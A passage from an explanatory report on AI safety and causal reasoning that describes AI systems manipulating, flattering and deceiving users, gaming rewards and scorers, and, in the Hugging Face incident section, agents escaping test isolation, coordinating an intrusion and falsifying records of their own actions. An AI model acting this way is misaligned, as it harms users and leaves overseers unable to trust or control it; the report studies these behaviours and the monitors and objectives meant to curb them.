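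The assessor behaves better than the planner because of its reward, and small changes to the reward could undo this. If teachers graded its comments after reading them, instead of supplying their grades beforehand, the comments could affect the reward by changing what the teachers believed, so the assessor would have an incentive to impress them. If the company released whichever version students liked best, that selection would bring back the incentive to win approval, as it did for Krueger and colleagues' learners.

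Developers could also change the planner's reward without changing its knowledge. Everitt and colleagues mention path-specific objectives, which leave chosen causal routes out of the reward calculation. The developers would compute the reward as though half of students thought their essays were good, whatever the planner wrote. Both replies would then score 0.6, and flattery would gain nothing. The planner's replies would still affect what students believe, but it would no longer choose them for that effect. This method needs a causal model of the student accurate enough to calculate her approval with her belief held fixed, so in this case safety depends on someone's causal understanding of people. The method wouldn't restrain a trial learner that kept counting real clicks.

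### Training on user feedback

The planner's incentive also applies in practice to language models that learn from people's ratings. Carroll and colleagues cite a possible early symptom: models sounded authoritative even when they were wrong, perhaps because confident wording had fooled the raters.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the incentive directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some of the simulated users rewarded replies that were bad for them. The models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users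 while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes left the models manipulating users in subtler ways.

Those models fall between the planner and the trial learner. They had learned a lot about people from text before the training began, and trial and error taught them which parts of that knowledge led to good feedback, though nobody gave them a theory of vulnerable people. The researchers used prompted programs as the users, so the experiment shows what feedback can teach a model but doesn't measure how often feedback from real users does so.

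In later experiments, people interacted with models that had hidden goals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites Sabour and colleagues' finding that such models could steer people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions using only a general knowledge of people, without instructions about which tactics to use.

Social media recommender systems are closer to the trial learner. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that the systems had learned to promote them. They add that users and publishers may share the blame, since both respond to what spreads. They also warn that some companies were considering training for long-term engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. A recommender can't make anyone addicted with a single post, but one that optimises over months could gradually shift a user's habits,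 which would be harder to detect.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their minds. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they rated their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus payment.

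The model always had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. With *explicit steering*, its instructions also included particular manipulative tactics to use. With *non-explicit steering*, they included the goal but no tactics, and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the model supported.

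| Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with reading the cards, talking to the explicitly steered model multiplied the odds of switching sides by 2.1 for policy, 3.4 for investments and 1.4 for health. Non-explicit steering multiplied them by 1.8 for policy and 3.1 for investments, but had no reliable effect for health. Fewer people acted on their new opinions. About 62% of those who had talked to the explicitly steered model staked their extra bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Neither kind of steering reliably increased donations to a cause or payments for a supplement.

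These figures measure all persuasion, including honest arguments. The effect for investments may have been large partly because people understood the choice better after a conversation than after reading cards. The effect for health may have been weak because participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject, or because the health cards were unusually convincing. The researchers presented those cards as reviews from focus groups, which may have made them more persuasive.

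The instructions greatly changed the model's tactics. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies under explicit steering contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates. Across three subjects and four outcomes, only three of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable difference, all favoring explicit steering.

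Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't show that appeals to fear and guilt fail, because the model may have used them more with people who were already resisting. The evidence for the overall conclusion is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, whereas explicit steering made the clearest difference in the health ones. The language model that counted the cues was right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% on difficult ones.

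Another comparison in the study bears more directly on the planner and the assessor. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model just to help simulated participants decide, manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies. The rate was 22.3% when they gave it a side to argue for without mentioning manipulation, and 64.5% when they explicitly told it to manipulate. The model's knowledge of people was the same each time, so the differences came from what it had been told to achieve and how.

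### What makes a model persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models with nearly 77,000 participants and found that tailoring messages to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. This suggests that a better understanding of individuals is not the main source of persuasive power. Making the models larger also helped only slightly. Post-training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better prompts by as much as 27%. These methods worked mostly by getting the models to include more factual claims in their replies, but they also made the claims less accurate.

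A reply full of relevant facts is often rational persuasion. But a reader who can't check thirty claims in a few minutes may be swayed by the number of claims, and if some are false, the reply also misrepresents the evidence. The models gradually moved from persuasion to manipulation, though no one asked them to lie, because the developers measured success by how much people's opinions changed.

Studies disagree about whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Matz and colleagues (2024) in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, and they suggest that the two groups may have meant different things by personalisation.

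Earlier experiments reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues found that AI models can be more persuasive than political consultants and other people given an incentive to persuade. Persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation, since good arguments change minds too. But this ability would give a considerable advantage to a system whose goal conflicts with its users' interests.

### Are more capable models more manipulative?

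Most evidence relevant to this question compares different models on the same test. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios in which a simulated user asks for help with something like a purchase, a career choice or an emotional problem. Each conversation lasts four turns. Another language model then scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, including flattery, false urgency and making the user dependent, for a maximum total of 150.

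Four models averaged above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Yue and colleagues compared these results with ratings from Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, which they had for 12 of the 13 models. The four most manipulative models were all among the five highest rated.

| Model | Arena rating | Average manipulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1492 | Above 30 |
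| GPT-5.4 | 1468 | Below 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1462 | Above 30 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1448 | Above 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1424 | Above 30 |

If manipulation were unrelated to ratings, the four most manipulative of twelve models would all be among the five highest rated about 1% of the time (5 of the 495 possible groups of four). This figure overstates the evidence, because Yue and colleagues could see the results when they chose where to divide high ratings from low. The models also aren't independent, since developers copy one another's training methods. And the highly rated models are mostly newer, so anything else that has changed over time could produce the same pattern.

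Arena ratings are also an awkward measure of capability here because they reflect which answers people like. Training a model heavily for approval might raise both its rating and its tendency to flatter. The comparison also does not isolate causal understanding.

The test mixes willingness with skill. Every assistant received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, so a high score could reflect how closely the assistant followed instructions. GPT-4o played the users, and its instructions gave them a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant appealed to one of the user's weaknesses. The scoring model was supposed to flag even faint signs of manipulation, and its scores correlated only 0.46 with human judges' scores.

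GPT-5.4 is a clear counterexample to the claim that capable models must be manipulative, but its result can't show why it scored low. Yue and colleagues suggest post-training, safety constraints or the design of its objective. The scoring may also have contributed, because the scorer also read each assistant's private reasoning for signs of a plan, and GPT-5.4 wrote the least reasoning, under a third as much as Kimi K2.6. The amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most and still scored lower than the top four.

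Yue and colleagues learned more by keeping the model the same and changing its instructions. When they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 additional goals, such as keeping the user talking, its scores rose by 0.70 points for creating dependence and 0.36 for emotional blackmail. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither change meaningfully affected how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. Both models understood people well enough to score highly with voters, but they responded quite differently to a goal that rewarded influence.

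### What understanding adds

The trial learner found a tactic that worked on the average student, but it would struggle with a more varied audience. Suppose a company has 50 kinds of customer and 20 kinds of message. Testing each combination 1,000 times would take a million trials. A planner that knows flattery works mainly on people who doubt their own ability could predict most of the results without running the trials, including the results for customers it had never encountered.

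Being able to tell people apart also makes it worthwhile to use some tactics that would otherwise fail. Suppose a tactic raises approval from 60% to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable to it, but lowers approval to 30% among everyone else. Used on everybody, it would lower average approval to about 31%, and a learner that couldn't distinguish between users would soon abandon it. Used only on the vulnerable 2%, it would raise the average to 60.6%. The company would hardly notice the change, but if it had a million users, the tactic would be used on 20,000 of them. The models that Williams and colleagues trained behaved much like this. The same reasoning may explain why personalisation added so little in the political experiments, if most of those arguments worked about equally well on most people.

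Causal understanding matters most when a system has only one chance to influence someone. An official signs a particular document once, so the system can't learn what works by trial and error on that official. With a good causal model, it could apply what it knows about other people or find an indirect route. If the clinic's manager ignores the company's emails but trusts her accountant, the system could write to the accountant instead. A trial learner would find that route only by chance. The assessor could work it out as easily as the planner, but its training would not reward it for sending the email.

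## Is a system that understands less safer?

Keeping the planner ignorant of how flattery works wouldn't necessarily stop the flattery, as the trial learner shows. A system that doesn't know what its actions do to people also can't tell when it is hurting them.

### What understanding prevents

The hospital records from the start of the report show the simplest benefit of causal understanding. A system that mistook the correlation for an effect would withhold the drug, and 20 fewer of the 200 patients would recover, even if the system's only goal was their recovery.

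Causal understanding also makes it possible to measure harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Suppose a doctor takes action a and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, such as giving no treatment, and let U measure how well off the patient is. Leaving out her other circumstances, the harm is

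$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\ U(y^*) - U(y)\}$

The formula weights each outcome y* that the default might have produced by its probability given what actually happened, and counts only the outcomes that would have been better for her.

In their example, a disease kills half of the people who have it. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%.

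| Per 100 patients | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| First treatment | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Second treatment | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. A trial that counts survivors gives the same result for both, so a system that learns only from such trials can't distinguish them. A system needs the counterfactual knowledge at the top of Pearl's hierarchy to prefer the first, as doctors do. It can then subtract the expected harm, multiplied by some number λ, from the benefit it is trying to achieve.

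Richens and colleagues prove that no objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can replace this knowledge. Under mild assumptions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it rank a needlessly harmful action among the best, even if the system retrained after the change. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not how often ordinary objectives go wrong in practice.

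Even a cautious assistant can choose badly if it doesn't reason about counterfactuals. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to manage an $80 investment that will return $100 on average, but could return much more or much less. If the assistant is strongly averse to variation in returns, it will cancel the investment rather than make a trade that adds a certain $10. It treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. By contrast, an assistant that is averse to causing harm never lowers her expected return.

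In a more realistic test, Richens and colleagues used a model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The model describes how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

The results depend on the default used for comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition of harm that uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. The results also depend on the causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an agent's expected harm relative to its own internal model, so an agent with a wrong model could cause real harm while avoiding harms that exist only in its model.

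### Putting some routes out of bounds

Path-specific objectives, which could stop the planner from gaining by flattery, also need a causal model. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, designed them for parts of the world that they call delicate. It is hard to write a reward for a delicate thing, and deliberate influence can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Training scores each action a by

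$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$

which is the reward the action would earn if the delicate part, Z, had turned out as it would have under a default action ā. An agent can still affect Z, but it gains nothing by doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates every plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

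The method works only if accidental effects on the delicate part are fairly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. It slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Tastes still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. For decisions made over several steps, trainers generally can't determine the quantities in the formula from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

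The trainers can run that simulator themselves, so some of the causal knowledge can stay outside the agent. An agent that weighs harm as it acts must have more of that knowledge itself. Richens and colleagues note that if λ is negative, their formula describes an agent that gives up some of its user's benefit to hurt her. Such an agent needs the same knowledge as one that avoids harm.

### A toy model of the trade-off

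The following model is an invention for this discussion, and its numbers don't measure any real system. Let c be a system's causal understanding, from 0 to 1, and p its propensity to pursue goals that nobody intended, also from 0 to 1. Then

$\text{harm} = 10(1-c) + 100\,p\,c^2$

The first term is harm from blunders, which disappears as understanding improves. The second is harm from competently pursuing unintended goals. It contains c squared on the assumption that the system has to find a harmful plan and carry it out, and that understanding helps with both.

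| Propensity p | Harm at c = 0 | Lowest harm | Harm at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1, at c = 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 5, at c = 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.75, at c = 0.25 | 20 |
| 0.2c | 10 | about 7.3, at c ≈ 0.41 | 20 |
| 0.2(1 − c) | 10 | 0, at c = 1 | 0 |

When p is 0.01, more understanding always reduces harm. When p is 0.2, it reduces harm only up to c = 0.25, and a system with full understanding does twice as much harm as one with none. Once p exceeds 0.05, the last step toward full understanding increases harm.

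That threshold is lower the worse the competent harm could be. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, because the unintended goals might lead to a catastrophe, the threshold would fall to 0.0005. Two people can therefore agree about a system's propensities and still disagree about whether to improve its understanding.

In the last two rows, p depends on c. If more understanding makes unintended goals more likely, harm is lowest at a middling level of understanding. If a system that understands people better is also better at learning what they intended, p falls as c rises and more understanding is always safer. In this model, the dispute over whether understanding and agency are separable is about whether p depends on c. There is too little evidence so far to tell which row is right. PropensityBench found almost no relation between a model's rating and its safety, but the most manipulative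 models in CogManip were among the highest rated.

In the model, a developer can reduce harm either by limiting the system's understanding or by reducing p. When p is 0.2, limiting understanding to the level that minimizes harm cuts harm from 20 to 8.75. Leaving understanding at 1 and reducing p to about 0.09 cuts harm by the same amount, and reducing p further cuts it more. Limiting understanding therefore makes sense mainly for a developer who can't reduce p or can't tell whether it has fallen.

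### Do capable models fail consistently?

Some researchers think that harm from future systems will mostly resemble the first term. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at the developer Anthropic, ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

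$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. If the answer is A, a model that picks B every time has only bias, and one that picks at random has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. They compare failures that come largely from bias to misalignment, and failures that come largely from variance to industrial accidents.

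The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how an AI system would respond to things like being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. For most tasks, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

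The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but noticeably less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly improved consistency in most cases. Averaging several answers improved it more, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

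Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than small ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail less consistently, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

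### What the incoherence score leaves out

RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a bad propensity. A small network that misses the lowest point of a surface, for example, isn't pursuing a rival goal. He also points out that the incoherence score is only a ratio, so a powerful model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent but could still pursue a harmful goal.

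Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that such a model would be much less worrying, because any goal it wrongly pursued would differ between copies and change over time. But the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and they revised their blog post.

The finding about long reasoning may be partly due to the questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. If so, answers reached through long reasoning would vary more, whichever model gave them.

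The most damaging criticism concerns the effect of scale. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model's most common answer to a question is right, the score counts practically all its error on that question as variance. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

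The score can therefore rise simply because a model has become more accurate. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong in the same way | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers to those questions | 50 | 10 |
| Occasional wrong answers to the other questions | 10 | 5 |
| Share of error counted as variance | 10/60, or 17% | 5/15, or 33% |

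The strong model makes half as many occasional slips as the weak one but scores twice as high for incoherence. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's data for three families of models using four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The claim that larger models are less coherent on hard questions therefore looks weak. The result about long reasoning may still hold, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy tends to lower the incoherence score.

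The study supports the conclusion that the models of 2025 often made erratic mistakes on hard tasks with clear right answers. It does not show that AI systems are merely incompetent, and so not dangerous in the way Carlsmith fears. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a gap, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The study therefore provides evidence about the blunders in the toy model but very little about p.

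Researchers who want to study p directly often train a model to misbehave, but these models are erratic too. Graham and colleagues asked each of their models 175 clear questions 20 times. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of about 1.06 incompatible positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained to write insecure code took about 2.4. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities. Such a model is a poor stand-in for a system that coherently pursues a bad goal, so experiments on it may understate the danger.

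### Safe because it can't

If a model fails at a harmful task even when skilled testers do their best to make it succeed, its goals hardly matter. Safety researchers call this reasoning an inability argument. In the toy model, p can't exceed 1, so the harm from unintended goals can't exceed 100c², which is 1 when c = 0.1. Inability arguments are attractive for weak systems because developers don't have to measure propensities, which are hard to test.

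But the limit rises to 25 at c = 0.5 and to 100 at c = 1, so the argument stops holding as models improve. Developers can't easily keep c low, because customers want agents that cope with change, which takes a causal model. Developers might instead withhold only the most dangerous knowledge, such as how their own security works, but a system that reasons well about causes could still work some of this out from what it observes.

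An inability argument can also fail even if the model doesn't change. Tests show what a model did with a particular scaffold, and it may be able to do more with a better one, as GPT-6 Astra's repairs in ACED showed. Several copies working together may succeed where one fails. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers usually have to remove some safeguards and let it try, which is safe only if the surrounding controls can contain whatever it is able to do.

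### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tests of this kind to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

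The testing organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached some goals that none could have reached alone, so testing the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do.

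Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

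These agents understood computer systems well enough to break into them but misunderstood what determined their own results. The harm came from a blunder and an unintended goal in combination, which the toy model can't represent because it treats them as separate terms. If the agents had understood the scorer better, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. But they could then have submitted the answers they had obtained by cheating, and OpenAI might have mistaken the results for real skill.

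The attack also shows the limits of Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance that goals will vary between copies. The agents often got in one another's way, as one would expect of a hot mess, but they shared an aim, which spread through their messages, and pursued it for days. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead. Statistics on separate attempts can't predict what agents will do when they communicate.

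Propensity made a large difference. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part. OpenAI later designed a test and found that ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could reduce the propensity to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These changes don't remove any causal knowledge from a model's weights. In the toy model, reducing p from 0.2 to 0.002 at full understanding would cut harm from 20 to 0.2. Still, a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, any one of which could start a message board.

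Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating its own failure. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

### What replaces inability

OpenAI now says that without sufficient safeguards, its strongest models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. It no longer argues that they couldn't do serious damage, and since the incident it has relied on other protections. It is isolating test environments more strictly, which limits the agents' affordances. It requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, both of which should lower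 p.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Agents may also learn to hide what they do. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

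These protections also need causal understanding, though not necessarily in the agent. A monitor has to predict what a series of commands will do, and a guardrail like Bengio and colleagues' has to estimate how much an action raises the risk of harm. If the agent understands the system much better than its monitor does, the monitor may approve an action because it can't predict its consequences. Either limiting the agent's understanding or improving the monitor would narrow that gap.

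### Does causal safety research mainly raise capability?

Research on causal reasoning may therefore help the agent as much as the people who guard against it. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) raised a general version of this worry. It compared safety tests with measures of general ability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the safety tests rose with general ability and training compute, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. The paper proposed that safety research should pursue goals that are measurably distinct from general capability.

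Much causal research looks vulnerable to this charge. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens and colleagues, concludes that its results support the view that AI systems will be severely limited without causal and counterfactual reasoning. A company that cares only about performance could take this as a reason to build it in. Training methods from Astorga and colleagues, among others, do make models better at such reasoning.

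Safety researchers who work on causal reasoning may add little to the pace of progress. Developers want better causal reasoning anyway, because customers pay for agents that can repair software or plan experiments. But if the capability would have arrived without the researchers, so would the safety that comes from making fewer blunders, and they can't claim credit for that safety.

A better reply is that some methods that use causal models make a system score worse on ordinary measures. The agent with the path-specific objective gets a reward of 1 when it could have had 10, and the less harmful dose of aripiprazole provides 2% less benefit. No one would adopt either method just to improve performance. A critic can answer that both methods require good causal models, and so give researchers a reason to build them. That is a real drawback, but it is smaller when the trainers can keep the causal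 model in a simulator instead of teaching it to the agent.

Some later tests, such as PropensityBench, come closer to separating safety from general ability, as Ren and colleagues wanted. But safety measures can still get mixed up with ability, sometimes in the opposite direction, so that ordinary progress looks like a new danger. For example, the incoherence score in the Hot Mess study can rise because a model has become more accurate.

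The charge is most convincing against research whose only result is a model that answers causal questions better. In the toy model, such research reduces harm when p is below 0.05 and can increase it when p is higher. No one knows p for a real system. Researchers who present this work as safety research could answer the charge by running the missing before-and-after test of harmful behaviour and publishing the result with the causal scores.
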